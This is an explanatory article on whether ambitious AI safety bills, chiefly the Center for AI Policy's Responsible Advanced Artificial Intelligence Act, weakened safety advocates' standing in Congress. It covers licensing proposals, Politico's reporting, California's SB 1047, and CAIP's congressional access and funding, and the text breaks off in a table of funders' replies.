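# Did ambitious AI safety bills damage safety advocates' credibility in Congress?

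## What did the ambitious AI safety bills ask Congress to do?

Between 2023 and 2025, groups worried about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence asked the United States Congress to put the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models, under federal supervision. Some proposals would have required developers to get government approval before training or releasing such a model. The best known was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (RAAIA), a complete bill that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, published in spring 2024. CAIP closed the following year. Critics say such proposals made congressional offices less willing to listen to safety advocates of any kind, while defenders say the proposals widened the range of policies that Congress would consider.

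### How outside groups bring ideas to Congress

Members of Congress rely on aides to meet advocates and draft bills, but few of those aides have a technical background. Outside groups provide expertise by sending witnesses to hearings and experts to briefings. Some also pay the salaries of fellows who work in congressional offices, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which was mainly about who funded these advocates, reported that such fellows appeared to be helping to write AI bills.

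Groups also propose edits to bills that an office has already drafted, and a small edit can matter a great deal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, Robin Swanson, who campaigned for California's consumer privacy law, said technology companies had asked for a seven-word change to a long, complex text that would have defeated the text's purpose. The Center for AI Policy offered offices free, confidential comments on their drafts, and its volunteers continued the service after the group closed.

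Model legislation is a whole bill that an outside group writes and invites members to adopt in full or in part. The text has no legal force, and it becomes a bill before Congress only if a member introduces it. CAIP posted RAAIA in March 2024 on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and offered to adapt portions of it to each office's needs. In 2025, CAIP added on its *Model Legislation* page that it would gladly help with a compromise bill or a separate bill containing a small part of the original, and that it did not need its name on the result. A model bill can therefore influence Congress without a sponsor, which makes its influence hard to trace.

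### Licences, thresholds and caps

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs government approval (a "permit" in RAAIA) before it trains or releases certain models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the legal research group LawAI divided a comprehensive regime into control over hardware, the creation of systems and their dissemination, and concluded that such a regime would probably require substantial new legislation. Approval can also become compulsory in practice without a statute, as the Center for American Progress argued in 2026 about a Trump administration framework that is voluntary on paper.

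A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The duties need not include obtaining a licence. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers above it to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and other technical material on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

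A compute cap is stricter, because it sets an amount of computation that nobody may exceed. Suppose Congress chose 10^26 FLOP for all three kinds of rule, and a company planned a training run twice that size. A plain threshold would require the company to report the run or submit to tests, a licensing rule would make it wait for approval, and a cap would forbid the run.

### Licensing had mainstream sponsors first

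A licensing proposal reached Congress about a year before CAIP's bill. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 Hill staffers of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman later confirmed the email's contents to Politico and said the document had not been final. The figure of 40 is Alstott's own, and it doesn't show how many of those staffers supported the proposal.

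The most prominent backer was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023, he proposed that AI companies meet a set of safety requirements, which could involve government licensing or registration. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had recently met at least 100 lawmakers and that Washington insiders deferred to him. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former White House official, also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee.

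Later in 2023 Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a legislative framework that included licensing. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, companies building advanced models would register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licences. In April 2024, the month of CAIP's formal launch, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the very largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney did not expect the proposal to pass that year because Congress is slow, particularly before an election.

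Licensing had opponents from the start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". IBM urged Congress to rely on legal liability instead. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risk bordered on "fearmongering". So before CAIP published anything, people in Washington were already debating licensing, the central mechanism of RAAIA, and its supporters already faced a good deal of hostility.

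### What RAAIA contained

CAIP's launch release of April 9, 2024, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a new agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, said the legislation was needed because private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, and the government must be able to step in quickly. That month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB*, the most thorough public account of it.

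The President would appoint the head of the agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Systems in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
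| Low concern | Initially, those that used under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | No restrictions |
| Medium concern | Initially, those at 10^24 FLOP or more that meet no higher tier's criteria | Developer registers the training plan in advance and tests every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Developer needs permits |
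| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Agency sets deployment requirements within 30 months |

The bill uses a compute threshold, 10^24, only to separate low-concern models from medium-concern ones. A medium-concern model becomes high-concern if it scores 80% on any of the benchmarks (standard tests of capability) that the bill lists, and the developer must then report the result and stop training. Mowshowitz, who supports regulating frontier models, thought 10^24 was too low. It is a hundredth of the figure that Hawley and Blumenthal chose in 2025.

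High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit would be specific to what was approved, so a substantial change to the hardware, the model or its user base would require a new application. Specialised tools such as fraud detection, self-driving cars and weather forecasting could use a fast-track form of under two pages, and a grandfather clause would cover existing systems.

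Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that besides requiring a permit, the bill would set up a registry of high-performance AI chips and make it a crime to buy, sell, give away or transport even one without the required form.

Developers would owe a duty of care and face strict civil liability, so victims would not have to prove negligence, with an exception for honest error. Private citizens could sue, and courts could add punitive damages. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. Crimes such as training a model after the agency had refused a permit, or defying an emergency order, would carry 10 to 25 years in prison.

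The emergency powers let the President declare an AI-related national security emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The agency's administrator could also act first, without the President, for a shorter period whose length was later disputed.

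### One developer's application

A company planning to train a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the medium-concern line, would start in the medium tier if it expected the model to be somewhat behind the frontier. It would register its plan with the agency, giving the model's purpose, the training location and the most computation it would use. It would then test the model every month.

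In the fourth month, the model scores 82% on one of the listed benchmarks, so the company has to halt and report. The system now counts as high-concern, and to continue, the company has to apply for hardware, training and weights permits. In the training application, it has to describe the most capable system it intends to build, explain why that would be safe, give a theory of how the model's abilities will develop, and commit to a plan in case the theory is wrong. No fixed checklist guarantees approval. The agency scores each application, partly on the applicant's resources and reputation.

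The agency randomly picks three of its "AI Judges", who are human officials, to decide on the training permit within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They approve it subject to an outside audit and a limit on computing use. Had they refused, the company could have gone to an appeal board and then to the courts. After training, the company applies for permission to deploy the model to a stated group of users, and another panel has 60 days to decide. The company must apply again if it later wants to offer the model to a substantially different group.

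The bill sets no compute cap that applies to every company. Each company names its own maximum in its training application, and a panel can attach a limit to an individual company's permit. A moratorium would temporarily stop training runs of any size. The top tier comes closest to a cap, because Mowshowitz read its draft criteria, which include mathematical proof that a system is robustly aligned, as ones that no such system could currently meet. But the tier depends on what a system can do, so a developer could reach it with a small training run or stay below it with a large one.

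### The objections and CAIP's replies

Chilson called RAAIA the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his policy career. He said it should slam shut the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. In his Reason article, he objected that the bill covered everything from weather forecasting to weapons, that open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity, and that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority.

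Green-Lowe answered those three points in a letter to the editor. He wrote that weather models were explicitly exempt. Open-source projects would pay no application fees, and regulators would have to treat them fairly. The emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them.

The reply about weather forecasting is mostly right. Forecasting is on the fast-track list, which may mean a two-page form rather than a full exemption, but either would be much less of a burden than Chilson implied. The reply about open source is inadequate, because waiving fees does not address the complaint about tracking users. Mowshowitz, who does not object to the bill's aim, worked out that a model with public weights would fail five of its eight deployment criteria. The two-month and six-month limits on emergency powers may both be in the text, if six months is the limit for an order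 that the President has approved. Green-Lowe's correction would then be right, but an unelected administrator could still close an industry for two months. Mowshowitz defended the powers on more basic grounds, suggesting that a President facing an imminent threat from an AI system could not reasonably be expected to ask Congress to pass a law instead.

Chilson's better argument concerned the rulemaking section, which Green-Lowe's letter did not address. The administrator could put urgent rules into force without the usual waiting period. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could reissue it after changing one material threshold or consequence by 20%, and it would legally count as new. Courts would need clear and convincing evidence before weakening a rule that made a definition stricter. Mowshowitz defended the urgent rules but called the 20% clause "shenanigans" and wanted it removed.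 A commenter on his review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and thought the bill would do more harm than good if anyone tried to enact it. Another valued it as a serious bill that would be ready if a crisis changed the politics.

Within days of RAAIA's launch, the commentator Jeremiah Johnson called the bill incompetent and said it would only set back AI regulation. Mowshowitz checked this by showing the text, without sharing his own opinion, to an acquaintance who works on political causes outside AI. The acquaintance considered it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", whose main mistake was to create a new agency when an existing one could do the job. This is one anonymous opinion from outside Congress, but it is evidence against the idea that any political professional would have found the bill laughable.

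CAIP's fullest reply was to redraft its bill as the Responsible AI Act of 2025, released in April of that year (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The new version exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training, had independent private auditors certify safeguards before the agency granted a deployment permit, and provided compensation for innocent parties in an emergency. It kept the permits, hardware rules, liability and emergency powers. CAIP conceded that the new text was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, and described it as roughly the minimum that would protect humanity.

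### What would count as damaged credibility

People who say that ambitious AI safety bills damaged safety advocates' credibility rarely say what evidence of this they would expect to see. Four things can be checked.

1. Fewer meetings. Offices that used to see CAIP or its allies would start to decline, or would send more junior staff. Congress's interest in AI rises and falls for other reasons, so a drop means little unless groups that never proposed licensing kept their access.
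2. Fewer sponsors or accepted edits. Members would stop putting their names to bills that safety groups support, or stop taking their suggested wording. Edits are the more sensitive measure, since CAIP was happy for offices to use its text without credit.
3. Worse treatment of other safety groups. An organisation that had nothing to do with RAAIA would lose invitations, meetings or support after April 2024. If only CAIP suffered, the bill may have been a mistake for CAIP, but it did not damage advocates in general.
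4. Lawmakers citing the proposals as a reason for distrust. A member or an aide would have to name RAAIA, or licensing, as the cause. Complaints from think-tank opponents such as Chilson do not meet this test, and neither do complaints like Venkatasubramanian's, which came six months before the bill's launch.

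## What did Politico report, and does it show that Hill staff were alienated?

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote four stories about the groups trying to influence Congress on AI. The stories contain plenty of hostility towards safety advocates, but hardly any of it comes from Hill staff. Most of it concerns the advocates' money or their preoccupation with catastrophe, and very little concerns how ambitious their proposals were.

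### From fellows to lobbyists

The October 2023 story, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced the money behind the AI fellows in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million to pay the first group of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. The critics in the story were mostly academics and ethics specialists. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

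None of the congressional aides who answered Bordelon criticised the fellows, though some were guarded. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson, for example, would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's spokesperson said the office benefited from fellows with a wide range of experience, and the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time. Offices rarely criticise their own staff to a reporter, so the statements are weak evidence that the fellows were valued, but the full-time hire is strong evidence.

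In December 2023, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* focused on effective altruists, followers of a movement that began by looking for the most cost-effective ways to help others and came to worry a great deal about AI catastrophe. More than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers told Bordelon that the movement's network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI. Several asked for anonymity because funders linked to the movement also supported their work. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult". Roel Dobbe, who studies systems safety at Delft University of Technology, had stopped describing his work as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now". Such damage to people outside the movement would matter a lot if it had happened in Congress, but Dobbe works in the Netherlands, and he objected to the movement's takeover of the subject, not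 to any bill.

In February 2024, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) mentioned CAIP's call for permits and emergency powers. CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, had registered their first lobbyists late in 2023, and each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in that year's final quarter. Critics of the lobbying thought the whole effort was a smokescreen that would head off regulation of problems such as job losses and discrimination, while making life harder for small AI companies. Asking for less regulation wouldn't reassure someone who suspects a safety group of trying to head it off.

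Politico Pro, the outlet's subscription service, covered RAAIA on the day of its launch, April 9. It reported that the bill had no congressional sponsors and that CAIP had, by Green-Lowe's count, held around 80 meetings on the Hill about it. Promoting a finished bill with no sponsor is unusual, and at least one sympathetic observer worried that day that it would backfire and shrink the Overton window. This was a prediction, and nobody on the Hill had yet been quoted as reacting that way.

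### What the critics objected to

The complaints across these stories fall into four kinds.

| Complaint | Who made it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ask | Robin Hanson, an economist; Representative Jay Obernolte | Advocates wanted "huge things"; licences were "the wrong path" |
| Speculative risk | Representatives Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu; Senator Cory Booker; several academics | Congress should attend to harms that AI already causes, such as bias |
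| Funding and ties to AI companies | Stretton; David Skaggs, a former congressman; several academics | Donors were placing people in Congress and might favour the leading AI companies |
| Manner | Hanson; Connell | Advocates were "out-of-touch and arrogant", or members of a "cult" |

Only complaints about how much advocates asked for bear directly on whether bills like RAAIA did damage. A group that wanted only voluntary standards would still have had to explain who funded it. It would also have faced opposition from Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, who objected to the subject itself. She called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction" at a hearing in October 2023, six months before RAAIA existed.

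Funding probably did cause some distrust on the Hill. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* mentioned emerging concerns in Congress about the ties of RAND, Jeff Alstott's employer. Alstott's licensing proposal did not prevent him from testifying before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

In the 2023 stories, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, came closest to saying that advocates asked for too much. He had heard that they were having trouble getting through. "They weren't playing the usual games of asking for modest, concrete things," he told Bordelon. This matches the critics' case almost exactly, but Hanson called what he had heard "rumors", he did not work on the Hill, and he was speaking four months before CAIP released its bill. He also mentioned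 the advocates' arrogance, so it is hard to tell whether that or the size of their requests was supposed to be causing the trouble.

An anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher in the same story described a different problem. The researcher said that scary talk impresses a policymaker for two meetings, but that the effect fades if advocates "never show up with something they can do about it". A defender of RAAIA could argue from this that having a bill in hand should help, although a critic could fairly reply that a staffer can't do much with a bill that has no chance of passing.

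Rounds is an example of a lawmaker who rejected a demand without turning away the people who made it. In December 2023 he said he was unwilling to put significant brakes on American AI companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. But he also told reporters that the prospect of an AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night, and his office still had two AI staffers whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies.

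### Why lawmakers cooled

By spring 2024, several influential members of Congress sounded less alarmed than they had a year earlier. Bordelon's May 2024 story quoted three of them, and those quotes are the strongest evidence in Politico that ambitious safety proposals were losing support.

Lieu, a California Democrat and co-chair of the House AI Task Force, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models, but he later told Politico that before legislating, Congress had to identify "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, said in an April interview that requiring licences for frontier AI was "the wrong path", and that more of his colleagues were coming to doubt it. He said AI could have serious harmful effects, but not "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Young, an Indiana Republican,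 said people grew more comfortable as they learned about the models, and came to think that "the steps our government has already taken are by-and-large appropriate steps".

Only Obernolte's remark is about licensing, and it counts against RAAIA's central mechanism. But Sam Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley had also supported licensing, and Obernolte said nothing about trusting safety advocates less. CAIP and its bill do not come up in any of the three remarks. Lieu's request for a specific harm is a complaint about evidence, and CAIP could have proposed a much less ambitious bill and still not met it.

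Lieu's doubts also began before April 2024. At a screening on Capitol Hill in November 2023, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, urged him to restrict the release of open-source AI models. He was noncommittal. Minutes later he told Bordelon he wasn't sure AI posed the kind of threat such groups described, and wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. He thought they were sincere, saying, "I believe that they believe what they're saying." Earlier that year he had introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon on its own, so he was willing to legislate against a catastrophic danger he could clearly identify.

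Politico attributed the cooling to lobbying. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included the chipmaker Nvidia, AI startups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico reported that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to tone down their rhetoric, and that Obernolte's comments about his colleagues followed months of conversations with IBM and its allies. About a week later, Axios (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were stepping up their visits to lawmakers' offices.

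The industry's lobbying effort was far larger than CAIP's. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on AI-related issues in 2023. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled that year to 460, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Both lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. They may be giving it too much credit, since most bills in Congress fail without anyone having to block them. Still, if lobbying on this scale explains the change of mood, the size of CAIP's request explains less of it.

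The two explanations can overlap, because ambitious proposals may have prompted the lobbying. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told reporters in November 2023 that open-source developers were "furious" and believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI". That anger came before RAAIA, but it was a response to the kind of restriction Javorsky wanted from Lieu. So ambitious requests could have hurt safety advocates by mobilising opponents, even if they offended no staffers.

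Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) argues that the opposition would have come anyway. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, he points out, and most would have had jobs even if no safety advocate had ever come to Washington. They would have noticed any bill that put serious duties on their employers. This argument is convincing for the largest companies but less so for open-source developers and startups, some of whom might not have joined the opposition if the early proposals had clearly exempted them.

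### What staff told advocates

No Hill staffer appears to have said publicly, in Politico or anywhere else, that CAIP's bill discredited safety advocates. Staff seldom criticise outside groups on the record, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Advocates' accounts of their meetings are more informative, although advocates had an interest in saying the meetings went well.

The most detailed account comes from an advocate using the name Orpheus, who held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with the pseudonymous writer hath, Orpheus described staff as surprisingly open-minded. Some shared bills their offices were drafting, and a few introduced Orpheus to members. Staff often asked whether there was draft legislation for the licensing regime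 Orpheus was proposing. Orpheus came away wishing there had been, because people took advocates with a written bill more seriously.

This is fairly good evidence that in mid-2023 staff did not find a licensing proposal offensive and that some wanted the kind of document CAIP later wrote, but it is not evidence of how they received that document. Orpheus also gave a reason to discount the staffers' friendliness: they are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never say that a meeting had left them with a worse impression of AI safety. Only about a tenth of offices were considering a leading role in AI legislation, and perhaps four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help.

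Green-Lowe's experience suggests that extreme requests do put staff off. He wrote in 2025 that when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas mandatory security audits brought "respectful interest" and invitations to return. Green-Lowe wrote RAAIA and was appealing for donations, so he had good reason to present his own proposal as acceptable, but he still concedes that some requests go too far. He does not say that staffers who ended those meetings then refused to see anyone else.

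He also offered a partisan reason for the change of mood. In a discussion of his 2025 essay, he said Republican staffers were waiting for the Trump administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. He said part of their party's resistance came from wanting to reject whatever President Biden had supported. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 included reporting requirements for advanced models and needed no Republican votes. Green-Lowe thought pushing for it without Republican support had been careless. If he is right, safety advocates lost some goodwill over a fairly modest measure because of how it was adopted.

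### California's bill without a licence

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a more modest proposal that did not require a licence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, it was the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* reported that developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train would have had to disclose how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. They would also have been liable for catastrophic harms and overseen by a state board.

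Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, opposed it anyway. In a letter dated August 15, they wrote that methods for managing AI risks were still at an early stage, and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of demonstrable problems such as misinformation and deepfakes. They also feared that it would hurt California's economy and open-source developers, who cannot control how others use their software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a passage that the Center for AI Policy reposted, Politico wrote that the bill's defeat showed "the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far".

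Dropping the licence did not end the complaints. SB 1047 was far milder than RAAIA, but the eight Democratic members, several of them from districts with a direct stake in technology, still thought it went too far and raised much the same objection as Foushee had the year before. Their reaction counts against the view that CAIP's mistake was to ask for permits. But the smaller request did much better with the lawmakers who had a vote. SB 1047 passed both chambers of California's legislature easily, and RAAIA never came close to that.

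The comparison has other weaknesses. Newsom said that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California, so the eight members had local employers to protect. Some may have wanted the federal government to make the rules. One of them, Scott Peters, later co-sponsored Obernolte's draft federal bill, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). SB 1047 was also close to becoming law, which gave opponents a reason to write letters, whereas members could safely ignore a model bill with no sponsor. The Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, so the movement's existing reputation might also have counted against the bill, though the members gave other reasons.

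Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argued that if even California would not enact a fairly minimal safety bill, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety rules was weak. Green-Lowe replied in his 2025 essay that people who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law would have looked insincere, which would have been worse. Leicht's worry is about losing in public, which can happen to a modest bill as easily as to an ambitious one.

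## Did the Center for AI Policy lose access or funding because of its bill?

CAIP seems to have kept its access to Congress after launching its bill, RAAIA. It lost its donors' confidence about a year later, but the bill was at most one reason among several. CAIP asked Congress for more than almost any other AI safety group and kept a count of its dealings with congressional offices, so it should have been among the first to notice if ambitious bills reduced advocates' access.

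### A launch without a sponsor

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted the text of RAAIA online a month before launching the bill in April 2024, on a page that matched it to one part of a 284-page AI safety plan by the company Gladstone AI. By the launch, CAIP had also held four staff briefings and about 80 meetings, but the bill still had no sponsor. Evidently no office wanted its name on the whole bill, but an office that found it too ambitious to sponsor could still find CAIP useful.

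The first public reactions came from outside Congress. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an anonymous post dated April 10 on the forum LessWrong, raised the worry that the launch would shrink the Overton window, but also expressed admiration for its integrity. According to Mowshowitz's review, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional".

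Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, attacked the severability clause, which sets out what courts should do if they find part of a law unconstitutional. RAAIA's clause called for courts to amend an invalid provision if striking it down would leave the law ineffective. Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz concluded that the clause was good law but admitted that it looked bad on first reading. Jules Robins, the only other person who answered his call to read the bill, thought it would be "a huge win" if Congress treated it as a starting point, but wasn't confident that it would.

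Chilson went furthest in trying to hold other groups responsible for RAAIA. In his Reason article, he compared it with California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety supported, and attributed both bills to "a radical E.A. faction", meaning effective altruists. He called SB 1047's language "deceptively milder", implying that its backers really wanted what the federal bill proposed. He would probably have opposed SB 1047 anyway, but RAAIA strengthened his argument.

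### The Hill record after April 2024

In a May 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe reported that CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings since it started in June 2023. If about 80 of them took place before the launch, the pace rose from roughly 8 a month to roughly 25. The 80 may include only meetings about RAAIA. But even if CAIP held twice that many meetings before the launch, about 250 came after it, and the monthly pace still rose slightly. The staff also grew, from five or fewer for most of the first year to ten by January 2025, so the increase doesn't prove that offices had become more interested.

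Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. At 25 meetings a month, that is about 75 people. Congress has 535 members, so he must have meant a fairly small group of key aides.

He made a better argument by pointing to the seniority of the people he met. He conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would offend. But CAIP met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee counsels, who also asked it for advice. Several offices invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

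CAIP staff also said they held eight briefings, which reached more than 150 aides, and that three offices accepted their edits to draft bills. Some of these edits gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe said the offices belonged to senior members but would not name them, because that would breach Washington etiquette. He also didn't date the edits, so some may have come before the launch.

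Public records support parts of this account. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows that outside lobbyists lobbied the House for CAIP in the third and fourth quarters, almost certainly of 2024, since CAIP registered its first lobbyist in December 2023 and closed in 2025. One of the lobbyists had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen, and another had been a fellow with Senate Democrats. The filings do not give the number of meetings.

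Congress's own pages are more useful. The House Science Committee's page for the *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists CAIP among eleven endorsers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The bill would create a federal centre for measuring AI safety, and the committee approved it in September 2024, five months after RAAIA's launch. Its sponsor, Obernolte, had rejected licensing that April, but whoever compiled the list evidently didn't think CAIP's name would embarrass him. In the committee's announcement, however, chairman Frank Lucas presented its AI bills as progress "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations", so CAIP was welcome as a supporter of bills that required very little of AI companies.

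By May 2025, CAIP had endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices had quoted it in their press releases. In June, fourteen months after RAAIA's launch, Senator Coons's office (2025) quoted Green-Lowe in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley. CAIP was running out of money at the time.

These figures wouldn't show whether an office had quietly given up on CAIP, and a sponsor collecting endorsements has little reason to turn one down. The figures also don't measure what happened to other safety groups. A former CAIP employee who later wrote about the closure gave the encouraging example of Representative Bill Foster, who visited a CAIP event in February 2025 where university teams demonstrated AI risks and later attended other AI safety events.

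Green-Lowe did describe losing credibility with congressional offices, but for a different reason. Aides asked which part of the public CAIP represented and whom it had consulted about its legislation, and CAIP had no persuasive answer when nobody was assigned to that work. A group with a modest bill would have faced the same questions.

### Opening bid or retreat?

CAIP never relied on RAAIA alone. Nine days after RAAIA's launch, it welcomed a bipartisan Senate bill in *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024). In December it praised a narrower bill from Romney and four other senators in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). It also wrote a yearly action plan of smaller measures. The 2025 plan covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers, with a model bill for each.

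CAIP saw the smaller bills as steps towards the large one. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), it urged Congress to pass them so that it could "move on to more ambitious AI policies" the following year. CAIP had also invited offices to use only parts of RAAIA, so it had a fallback from the start.

Negotiators often open by asking for more than they want, but Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than RAAIA. He said CAIP had picked the strongest policies that congressional staff would still listen to. Groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation focused more on bills that were likelier to pass, and CAIP left most of that work to them.

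CAIP might have lost access even if it had never written a bill, because it publicly scolded senators whose goodwill any safety group would have wanted. After the Senate's bipartisan AI working group, which included Rounds and Young, published its policy roadmap, CAIP responded with *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*. In it, Green-Lowe complained that the roadmap had "no destination" and offered RAAIA as an example of real legislation.

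The Responsible AI Act of April 2025 was more of a retreat. It exempted smaller developers and replaced the rule on transfers of single chips with a reporting requirement for wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. Some of these concessions answered complaints that Chilson had made, but the government could still block a model's deployment. Green-Lowe described the new scheme as more Republican-friendly, and the Republicans' victory in the 2024 elections explains the redesign at least as well as any rebuff over the first version.

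### Why the money ran out

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for its team of ten. That was easy to raise in 2024, and Green-Lowe recalled several donors writing six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. By May CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly a month, and by the summer it had stopped work.

The timing makes it harder to blame the bill. RAAIA was public from March 2024, and Green-Lowe said that hiring, not money, held CAIP back that year. Donors may have changed their minds slowly, but they didn't pull back when the bill was released.

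Green-Lowe later published or described the replies he had received from funders.

| Funder | What it told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups; it admired CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes" |
| Longview Philanthropy | CAIP was doing good work, but there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund |
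| Long-Term Future Fund | A form rejection in March 2024; one manager found political advocacy unpromising, and another feared CAIP would trade honesty about extinction for influence |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier donor | One adviser preferred other policy groups; another was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me" |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No reason |

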